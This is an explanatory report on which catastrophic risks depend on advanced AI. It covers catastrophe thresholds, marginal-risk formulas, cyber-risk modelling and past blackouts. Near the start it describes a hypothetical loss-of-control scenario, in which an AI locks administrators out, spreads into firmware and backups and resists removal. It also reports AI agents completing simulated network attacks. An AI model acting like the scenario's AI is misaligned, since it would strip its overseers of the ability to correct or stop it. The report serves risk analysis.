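# Which catastrophic risks require advanced AI, and which are limited mainly by other factors

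## What counts as a catastrophe, and what does it mean to need advanced AI?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event whose deaths or losses pass a stated threshold. Pandemics, wars and storms posed such risks long before AI existed. In recent years researchers, companies and legislators have added AI to the list, both as a danger in its own right and as a tool that could make older dangers worse. The difference matters because restricting AI does little about a disaster that would happen without it.

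In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy hit the north-eastern United States, where it affected 22 million people in New York and New Jersey alone. Large areas lost power, ports closed, and the storm disrupted hospitals, transport and financial markets. AI played no part in this, and a storm of the same strength would do similar damage in a world without AI.

A takeover by AI systems could not happen without AI. In such a takeover, which researchers call loss of control, the systems gain control of things people depend on and act against their operators' intentions, and nobody can correct or stop them. In a scenario Kalra and Boudreaux wrote in 2025, a country hands the defence of its computer networks to an AI that pursues "perfect security". The AI takes away the administrators' access, spreads into firmware and backups, and resists removal while essential services fail.

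The two cases are more alike in their effects than in their causes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI and prepare for it, puts the cost of the Kalra and Boudreaux scenario at $13.3 trillion, the midpoint of a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. It bases this estimate on what Sandy and Hurricane Maria would have cost had they struck the whole country. The estimate is very rough, since the range is twentyfold, and the analogy covers only the damage, not how likely the scenario is.

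### How much damage makes a catastrophe

California's legislature set a low bar in Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and archived by AGORA (2025) as *California SB 53 September 2025*. The bill covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or that cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Fifty-one serious injuries and no deaths would be enough, although people often shorten the threshold to "50 deaths". A frontier AI model must also have contributed materially, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Hurricane Sandy could not have qualified, because no AI model contributed to it. The threshold of 50 people is a convention, and an earlier version of the bill,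 in a California Assembly committee analysis, set it at 100.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), by Matthew van der Merwe, uses a financial threshold a hundred times higher, examining an attack that costs $100 billion. He estimates that this would take a blackout of roughly a week for around 100 million people, about ten thousand times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. The North American blackout of 2003 cost far less, up to $6 billion according to an estimate repeated in *Power Grid Cybersecurity* (2025), a policy white paper.

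Forecasting tournaments use a much higher threshold. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute presented in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, ran from June to October 2022 with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Institute used the same definition in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. With a little over eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the casualty threshold in the Californian law.

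A threshold of "a tenth of humanity" can refer to people affected or people killed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and civilisation can still recover. It gives the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as an example. That pandemic would not meet the Institute's test, because it killed well under a tenth of the people then alive.

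Other definitions fall in between. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophe as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about harms of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its 2026 panel about a smaller AI-driven event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

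Several of these definitions set one threshold for the number of people harmed and another for financial loss, and an event that meets either one counts as a catastrophe. Dividing the financial threshold by the number of people shows how differently the definitions weigh financial loss against harm to people.

| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
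| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | at least 50 killed | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| OpenAI, severe harm | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | about $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million killed | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |

These ratios affect which events count as catastrophes, though nobody proposed them as the price of a life. On the scale of Saeri and colleagues, a blackout that cost $110 billion and killed 2,000 people would be a catastrophe because of the money, even though the threshold for deaths is a million. Their scale also treats permanent authoritarian rule as equivalent to a million deaths, but they acknowledge that it might belong nearer to a hundred million.

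An estimate of "the chance of an AI catastrophe" should state its threshold, because the threshold can affect the estimate more than anything else. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of the smaller AI-driven event by 2050. The median for an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

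A threshold for single incidents leaves out harm that builds up in small amounts, however large the total. Power disturbances cost the United States at least $119 billion a year, according to *Power Grid Cybersecurity*. That total is above the $100 billion threshold, but an ordinary year of them isn't usually called a catastrophe. Cybercrime damage also builds up this way, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a worldwide figure of about $500 billion a year, from an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

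Another weakness of money thresholds is that they depend on a model of what an outage costs. In 2015 the insurer Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge estimated that a blackout of about four days in the north-eastern United States would cost $243 billion (Fortune, 2015). That is more than twice van der Merwe's $100 billion, for a shorter outage. It is safer to compare outages by how many people lose power and for how long than by dollar losses.

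### What advanced AI is, and what it can do in late 2026

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at or beyond the frontier of late 2026, including agents that carry out long tasks on their own. A program that only forecasts electricity demand falls outside the definition, however good it is. The Californian law instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Computing power is easier to verify than ability, but it is a proxy for ability that quickly becomes outdated, and the legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year from 2027.

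The best AI systems now write and run software, use other programs as tools, and work for hours towards a goal with little supervision. These abilities extend to breaking into computer networks. Anterola and colleagues describe tests in which Folkerts and colleagues had AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and newer models got further. Anterola and colleagues consider simulated networks like this the best public measure of AI hacking ability, but warn that they do not directly estimate success in real crime. Governments have begun to treat the strongest systems as sensitive technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. But AI systems are still software, so to move anything in the physical world they need machines they can operate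 or people who will act for them.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the number of capable actors, that comes from using AI. Anterola and colleagues build both effects into a formula for the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when it does. The harm that AI adds is the product of the three with AI minus their product without it. In a hypothetical case, ten attempts a year, a 1% chance of success and $1 billion of harm per success give an expected annual loss of $100 million. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected loss rises to $400 million, so AI adds $300 million. AI could also raise h by making each successful attack more damaging.

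Whether a catastrophe needs AI depends on what "without AI" includes. Marginal risk is the risk AI adds beyond what the same actors could do with other available resources, such as a search engine, a textbook, software bought from criminals or a hired expert. Comparing a person who has a chatbot with a person who has none of these overstates the marginal risk. California's SB 53 uses a version of this idea, leaving out risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes a related idea among its five criteria, requiring a risk to be "net new" for the company to track it.

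Companies do not always use the same baseline. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is defined relative to a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's has no stated baseline. OpenAI's use of "marginal risk" also takes account of what other developers do. That may be reasonable when one company is deciding on one release, but it cannot measure how much AI as a whole contributes. If five companies release equally dangerous models and each compares its own with the other four, each can conclude that it has added almost no risk. To judge whether a catastrophe requires advanced AI, we need a baseline without advanced AI from any developer.

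### Independent, assisted, dependent

For a given threshold, p₀ is the chance of an event that passes it in a world without advanced AI, and p₁ is the chance in a world with advanced AI. If p₀ is above zero and p₁ is about the same, the risk is AI-independent, as with a regional blackout caused by a storm.

If p₀ is above zero and p₁ is clearly higher, the risk is AI-assisted. Large losses from online fraud and other cybercrime are an example. Criminals caused such losses before advanced AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, though the rise has more than one possible cause. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The difference is a forecast of at least the part of AI's contribution that depends on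 how fast it improves.

A risk is AI-dependent if p₀ is zero and p₁ is not. A takeover by AI systems is AI-dependent by definition, since it can't happen without them. Other risks might be AI-dependent only in practice, because no person or government can currently cause the event without AI. Those risks would stop being AI-dependent if someone found another way to cause it.

AI can also make p₁ lower than p₀. The Californian legislators mention wildfire forecasting among AI's benefits, and a tool that finds weaknesses in software helps the people who repair it as well as those who break in.

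People often confuse the claim that AI can be used to cause a catastrophe with the claim that the catastrophe needs AI. One plausible way to cause it with AI is enough to support the first claim, but the second is false if the catastrophe can happen any other way. For example, a pandemic killed 50 million people in 1918, so a pandemic of that size doesn't need AI, whatever AI could do for a maker of biological weapons. Whether AI makes another such pandemic more likely is a separate question, and it could.

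Lists of AI risks mostly support the weaker claim. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if current practices continue. They were estimating how severe AI-related harm could be, not how much of the same harm would occur by other means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes from any cause as well as from AI, which is closer to the question. The median expert attributes to AI about two-thirds of the total risk of losing a tenth of humanity this century if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The forecasters' written explanations show why these shares are hard to interpret. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others disagreed and treated the other dangers as independent of AI. But AI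 may well be present in a catastrophe that would have happened without it. A p₀ above zero also doesn't identify the limiting factor, which is the condition whose absence does most to prevent the catastrophe. Identifying that factor requires a separate test.

A risk can also change class as the threshold rises. Small events usually have many possible causes and many people able to bring them about. As the threshold rises, p₀ falls, and it may eventually reach zero while p₁ does not, which turns an AI-assisted risk into an AI-dependent one. Cyberattacks on power grids show why the threshold must be set before a risk is classified. Hackers have cut off electricity without advanced AI, so p₀ is above zero at a low threshold. There is no precedent at $100 billion, and van der Merwe judges that attacks at $10 billion look qualitatively easier. The lack of precedent does not establish that p₀ is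 zero at $100 billion, since somebody may have had the means and chosen not to use them.

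## How can one tell whether AI or something else is the limiting factor?

AI that supplies missing skills matters a great deal if people would cause a catastrophe but lack the skill, and hardly at all if they lack a motive. Listing all the conditions that the catastrophe requires helps to tell such cases apart.

For a deliberate attack, somebody must be willing to try. The attackers need knowledge, then materials or access, and they have to coordinate the people and the work. The attack must take effect at a scale that passes the threshold, and the response, whether by police, doctors or repair crews, must fail to contain it. Multiplying along the chain gives

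expected events per year = attempts per year × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Willingness sets the number of attempts. Each r is a conditional success rate, the share of attempts reaching a stage that then pass it. Multiplied together, these rates give the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is P in the formula of Anterola and colleagues. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers analyse nuclear plants in much the same way, by tracing the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimating how likely each sequence is. For accidents and natural disasters, equipment faults or storms take the place of attempts.

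### Finding the narrowest stage

Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack. Of these, 30% acquire the knowledge, 5% of those obtain the materials, and 10% of the groups with both cause harm above the threshold. That last rate combines the chances that the group coordinates, that the attack works at scale, and that the response fails. The expected number of catastrophes is 10 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.015 a year.

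| Change | Expected events a year | One event in about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 67 years |
| Knowledge rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.045 | 22 years |
| Materials rate rises from 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.15 | 7 years |
| Attempts rise from 10 to 100 | 0.15 | 7 years |

Because no rate can exceed 1, improving a single stage multiplies the risk by at most 1 divided by its present rate. In the example, perfect teaching for everyone who tries would multiply the risk by 3.3. Perfecting the materials stage instead would multiply it by 20, and perfecting the final stage would multiply it by 10. The number of attempts has no such limit, and a thousand attempts a year at the original rates would give 1.5 catastrophes a year.

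One reason to treat software attacks separately from attacks with physical weapons is that AI could run intrusions at machine speed. Anterola and colleagues note that the number of attacks may then depend on what the AI can do rather than on the number of attackers. An attack that uses up scarce materials and trained people each time can't be multiplied in this way.

Materials are the limiting factor in the example because they have the lowest rate, but AI may not be able to raise that rate much. If AI lifts the knowledge rate from 0.3 to 0.9 and the materials rate only from 0.05 to 0.06, the risk rises by a factor of 3.6, mostly because of knowledge. The risk is then AI-assisted, but materials are still the limiting factor, since a lack of them stops 94% of the groups that know what to do.

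If a success rate is zero without AI, there is no finite limit on how many times AI could multiply it. If only AI can raise the rate above zero, the risk depends on AI. Willingness to attack can also be the limiting factor. If nobody attempts an attack, the expected number of events stays at zero however much AI raises the success rates, unless AI also gives someone a reason to try.

### Where the chain misleads

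The example changes one number at a time, but a general-purpose system may help with several stages at once. If AI doubled all three rates, the risk would rise eightfold, to 0.12 events a year. If it also doubled the number of attempts, the risk would rise sixteenfold. Modest gains at every stage can therefore raise the risk more than a large gain at one stage, so a test that finds only modest help at each stage doesn't rule out a large increase in the overall risk.

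Success at one stage can also be correlated with success at another. Suppose half of all groups are competent and pass each of two stages half the time, while the rest pass each stage a tenth of the time. The average pass rate at each stage is 0.3, so multiplying the averages gives 0.09. But 0.13 of groups pass both, because groups that pass one stage are more likely to be competent. The chain formula is exact if each rate is conditional on passing the earlier stages, but people often estimate the stages separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

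Attackers also switch routes. A hacker who can't trick an employee into giving up a password may exploit a flaw in the company's software instead. If two independent routes work with chances a and b, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two independent routes through a stage have success chances of 0.05 and 0.04, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.088. Blocking the better route lowers this to 0.04, a cut of a little over half. AI can also raise the chance of passing a stage by opening a new route, even if the old route gets no easier. An analyst who assumes such a stage has only one route will understate the risk.

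Finally, defenders use AI too. If AI doubles the number of attempts but halves the chance that the response fails, the expected number of catastrophes stays the same. The net change in risk could be much smaller than an estimate that counts only the attackers' gains, or even negative.

### Comparing with what people can do already

A chain needs two sets of rates, one with AI and one without. In the debate over AI misuse, the usual guide to making that comparison comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know how much danger a developer adds by releasing an open model, meaning one whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, gives the six steps of their framework:

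1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence or analysis of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how difficult it would be to defend against that marginal risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The framework explicitly includes defence, which is easy to forget when using the chain alone. It also explains how two people can disagree while addressing different questions. One shows that a chatbot gives out dangerous information, which bears on step 4, and the other replies that the same information is in a library, which bears on step 2. Both can be right, but neither has measured the marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that past work had covered different parts of the framework under different assumptions, and that the research available in early 2024 was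 not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Insufficient evidence of a marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is small. The evidence on hacking has also grown since then, because AI agents have begun to complete whole simulated attacks. To test whether a catastrophe needs AI at all, steps 2 and 3 must exclude all advanced AI, not only open models.

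### How SaferAI estimates the rates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed public attempt to quantify such chains. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing by amateurs, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Multiplying these gives an expected annual loss in dollars.

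The researchers divided an attack's chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 hacking tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. They then estimated every number for a baseline world in which attackers have no AI able to solve even the easiest test task in the study. They based these estimates on historical rates, case studies and reports by governments and security companies, and an outside expert reviewed each model.

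To add AI to their model, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI had to link scores on hacking tests to crime. Touzet and colleagues call such scores input parameters to a risk model. The scores don't measure risk on their own, because they leave out who the attackers are, whom they target and how the harm comes about. Murray's team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts then estimated how each number in the chain would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

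The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against small companies, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value and a confidence level for each. The experts discussed their answers and then estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the results by repeatedly drawing a value for each quantity from one expert's range and multiplying the values, which produced a spread of possible losses.

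Asking this much of human experts was not feasible for all nine scenarios, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts' estimates reflected an assumption that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The estimates also often had narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the expected loss by cutting off high values. No single quantity drove the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, although it has no mathematical upper limit. The reasons given in the simulated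 experts' responses were the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure.

The team favoured attacks with a long record and left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference. Having chosen the scenarios this way, the team was likely to find increases in most of them, so the result of seven out of nine doesn't generalise to cybercrime as a whole.

The simulated experts are a bigger problem. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare them with people, their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps compound, the increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large. The other eight results may therefore be too low. The human answers were also uneven. One expert gave a figure that was a third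 of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, so even the baseline estimates without AI are weak. The team also assumes that attackers get round the developer's safeguards, and it leaves out any improvement in defence on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Both choices raise the estimates. The team's reference model solved 55% of Cybench, one of the tests used, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected that test as an indicator because the best models solved about 93% of it.

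For catastrophes, the method's most serious weakness is how it handles extremes. A few enormous attacks may account for much of the expected damage, and experts who give an average and a range are unlikely to allow for them properly. The method also fails when an attack has no precedent, a problem that all AI-dependent risks share. If no amateur hacker has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts. Multiplying those figures still gives zero, so someone has to choose the new values outright.

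### The $67.9 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues built on the SaferAI method to estimate the yearly harm from a single model. They took Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and supposed that anyone could use it through a public interface. They began with $500 billion a year as the worldwide cost of cybercrime without AI and divided it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind,

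added harm = q × N₀ × P × h

N₀ is the number of attempts a year without AI, and q is the fraction by which AI increases that number. P is now the success rate of the extra attempts alone, and h is still the harm per success. For phishing that steals passwords, they assumed 80 million attempts, 20% more with AI, a 12% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which adds $19.2 billion of harm a year. For ransomware and similar intrusions against larger organisations, they assumed 50,000 attempts, 10% more with AI, a 60% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which adds $12 billion. The added harm across all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year.

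The 60% success rate is one of the few inputs based on a direct measurement. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs, though an earlier evaluation had reported three of ten. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each step, which gave 8.4%. They do not resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% would reduce skilled intrusions' contribution from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. It would also mean that attackers with AI do far worse than attackers without it, whose assumed success rate is 50%.

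Most of the other inputs are the researchers' judgement. They chose the ten baseline rows to total $500 billion, and they say the large share for crude, high-volume attacks is a modelling choice. Those attacks account for $49.65 billion of the result. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion, so the result depends little on the advanced hacking ability that prompted the exercise.

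The figure could be too high because it leaves out defensive AI. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the harm from crude attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. It could also be too low, because the formula counts only the extra attempts. If the existing 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, that would add $16 billion. Because the $500 billion baseline is uncertain, the total could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

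These estimates are weak evidence about catastrophes, because most of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes far below a catastrophic threshold. No row covers an attack that costs $100 billion. The two rows closest to a catastrophe cover disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion per success, and compromise on a national scale, at $10 billion. Together they add only about $10 million a year, because Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI would bring 2% more attempts and that nearly all of these would fail. They reason that such operations need rare access, long concealment and strategic intent, which they do not expect a model like Mythos Preview to supply. They may be right, but the low figure follows from their assumption about the limiting factor, so it is not evidence for that assumption.

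### Estimating events that hardly ever happen

We usually check an estimated rate by counting events over time, but this takes too long when the events are rare. If catastrophes strike independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). At the invented example's rate of 0.015 a year, there is a 64% chance of no catastrophe in thirty years. At three times that rate the chance is still 26%, so we couldn't tell from thirty years without a catastrophe which rate is correct. If AI had raised the rate tenfold three years ago, the chance of no catastrophe since then would also be 64%. The absence of catastrophes since capable AI arrived is therefore weak evidence that AI has not changed the rate.

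Estimating each stage separately doesn't solve the problem, because the errors multiply along with the rates. If each of the three rates in the example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anywhere from one catastrophe in 1,800 years to one in two and a half years. It would reach those extremes only if all three errors went in the same direction, but an expert who is too optimistic about one stage may well be too optimistic about the others. Where data on rare events are missing, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Even choosing a band requires judgement for deliberate biological attacks, because there is almost no modern record of sophisticated ones.

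Adding up known scenarios also leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past events miss the last two groups. To address this, the paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. A US federal terrorism insurance programme has already asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

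Writing a scenario out in full can raise an estimate, but it can also lower it by exposing steps that are unlikely to work. An underwriter's probability for an unprecedented event is still a judgement, though, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

Comparing stages is more reliable than forecasting the total risk because it doesn't require knowing how many attempts there will be. If everything else stays the same, tripling the share of attempts that pass the knowledge stage triples the risk. A stage that nine in ten attempts already pass can't be the limiting factor, because even a perfect AI could raise the risk by only 11% by helping with it. These comparisons do require evidence of where real attempts have failed, which attackers and victims both have reasons to hide.

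## How much harm do power failures cause without AI?

Large blackouts happened well before advanced AI existed, so we can partly judge p₀, the chance of a catastrophe without AI, from past power failures. Most of the largest were accidents that began with weather, ordinary faults or mistakes. Lines and generators fail somewhere every day, but the grid usually contains these local failures before they cause a catastrophe.

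### How grids fail and recover

Grids can store only a little of the electricity they carry, so generators must produce almost exactly as much as customers are using at each moment. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second in North America, or 50 in Europe. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Large deviations can damage turbines, so generators disconnect automatically when they occur. When the frequency falls too far, automatic switches cut power to blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running, a step called load shedding.

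Power flows along every available path at once, with more of it on the paths that resist it least, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains. Operators therefore can't steer it down a chosen line, and when a line fails, its power immediately moves to the others. Suppose three identical lines carry 400 megawatts (MW) each and can safely carry 500. If one fails, the other two must carry 600 each, so protective equipment disconnects them too. This is a cascading failure, in which the loss of one component overloads or disconnects others in turn. To prevent it, operators try to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or generator. In the example, that would mean keeping each line below about 333 MW.

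A protective disconnection, or trip, usually leaves the equipment intact, but restarting a dead grid still takes hours. Most power stations need electricity from outside to run their own pumps and fans. Operators first start the few that can start alone, often hydroelectric or gas plants, and use them to power others. They then reconnect customers in small steps, so that demand never exceeds supply, and join the restored areas. After an Indian blackout in 2012, one hydroelectric unit took 7 hours and 44 minutes to start, according to *Report No. 18 of 2014* (2014) by CAG of India, the state auditor.

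Recovery takes far longer if large transformers, which change the voltage between parts of the grid, are damaged beyond repair. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and a few factories build them to order. Without a suitable spare, a utility may wait a year or more for a replacement. Engineers can often route power around one lost transformer, but not around many in the same region.

### Four large blackouts

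The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force put the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. The blackout began in Ohio, where alarm computers at a utility, FirstEnergy, failed in the early afternoon. Its operators did not realise how weak their network had become as three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped. Smaller lines then overloaded, and another major line tripped just before 16:06. About six minutes later, the north-eastern grid had split into isolated sections, many of which lost power. The Task Force concluded that better compliance with reliability rules could have prevented the blackout.

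India's grid failed on 30 July 2012 and again, over a larger area, the next day. Several lines between the western and northern regions were out of service, and northern states were drawing more power than scheduled through the one main line that remained. On both days a protective relay disconnected that line because of the heavy load, although the line had no fault. Power then surged through the eastern grid instead, and more lines tripped. India's official Enquiry Committee (2012) found no evidence of a cyberattack.

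About 620 million people lived in the area of the second Indian blackout, though *A Worrisome Blackout in India* (Narayan, 2012) put the number at over 700 million. Only about 320 million people there had electricity before the blackout. Operators restored most of the supply in two to eight hours, depending on the region. There is no reliable figure for deaths or cost.

In Texas in February 2021, a winter storm froze gas wells and power stations as demand for heating rose sharply. The grid operator ordered utilities to cut off millions of customers, many of them for days, to prevent a total collapse that would have required restarting the grid from nothing. It later said that the grid had been minutes from such a collapse.

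The Texas death toll depends on the method of counting. The Texas Department of State Health Services (2021) confirmed 246 deaths, counting only those that a medical certifier had linked to the storm. BuzzFeed News' *Texas Storm And Outages Killed Hundreds More People Than The State Says* estimated excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected in a normal week. Its best estimate was about 700, and KUT (2021), a Texas radio station, reported the range as 426 to 978. The higher estimate is probably closer to the truth, because death certificates rarely mention a power cut when a sick person dies at home. Excess deaths do include people whom the cold would have killed even without the outages, but according to the World Socialist Web Site (2021), neighbouring states without long, widespread outages had no similar rise.

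Cost estimates for the Texas storm are also uncertain. The San Antonio Current gives a figure of $195 billion without a source, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported a range of $80 billion to $130 billion. Both include damage from the storm itself, such as burst pipes. Even so, the storm may have passed van der Merwe's $100 billion threshold.

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power because the voltage rose too high, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Operators control voltage through reactive power, a part of the current that does no useful work but raises the voltage where equipment supplies it and lowers it where equipment absorbs it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the official investigation organised by Europe's association of grid operators, found no single root cause:

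- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, against 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected.
- Many wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules required.
- Staff had to switch on by hand the devices that absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32.

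Operators had just calmed oscillations in the grid, using measures that also raised the voltage. Starting at 12:32:57, three groups of generators in southern and western Spain disconnected within 20 seconds, removing about 2,000 MW of generation. Some had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Load shedding started automatically but could not help, because cutting off customers does not lower the voltage.

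After the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Spain's employers' confederation estimated that the blackout cost Spain about €1.6 billion. The official count was eight deaths, but *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal.

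We can compare these blackouts by multiplying the number of people who lost power by the number of days they went without it. In the table, we assume an average of one day for the 2003 blackout. For Texas, we use a University of Houston survey, which found that 69% of residents lost power for an average of 42 hours.

| Blackout | People without power | Average duration | Person-days without power |
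|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern America, 2003 | 50 million | about 1 day | about 50 million |
| India, 31 July 2012 | 320 million | 5 to 8 hours | 67 to 107 million |
| Texas, 2021 | 20 million | 42 hours | 35 million |
| Iberia, 2025 | 55 million | about 10 hours | 23 million |

These figures are rough, and the one for 2003 is the least reliable. If all 50 million people had been without power for four days, the total would be 200 million person-days. Van der Merwe's threshold, a week-long blackout for 100 million people, is 700 million person-days, roughly seven to ten times the Indian total. Accidents have come much closer to that threshold than any cyberattack on a grid has.

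Person-days are a poor guide to cost, though, because a shorter blackout in severe weather can cost more than a longer one in mild weather. The 2003 blackout cost roughly $80 to $200 per person-day, and van der Merwe's threshold implies about $143. The Dallas range for Texas is more than $2,000 per person-day because so much of the loss was storm damage.

### How people die in blackouts

During a power failure, generators and fuel-burning heaters can fill a room with carbon monoxide, and candles can start fires. Such causes accounted for four of the eight official deaths in the 2025 Iberian blackout. Other people depend on electrical equipment to stay alive, and home ventilators and oxygen machines failed during that blackout. Euro Weekly News' *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (2026) describes a 77-year-old woman in Portugal who died when her ventilator's battery ran out before help reached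 her. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Insurance Journal (2022) reported that hypothermia caused 161 of the 246 official deaths in Texas, and that 125 of those 161 people were 60 or older. Another 25 people died because the storm worsened an existing illness, in some cases by interrupting dialysis or oxygen treatment, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

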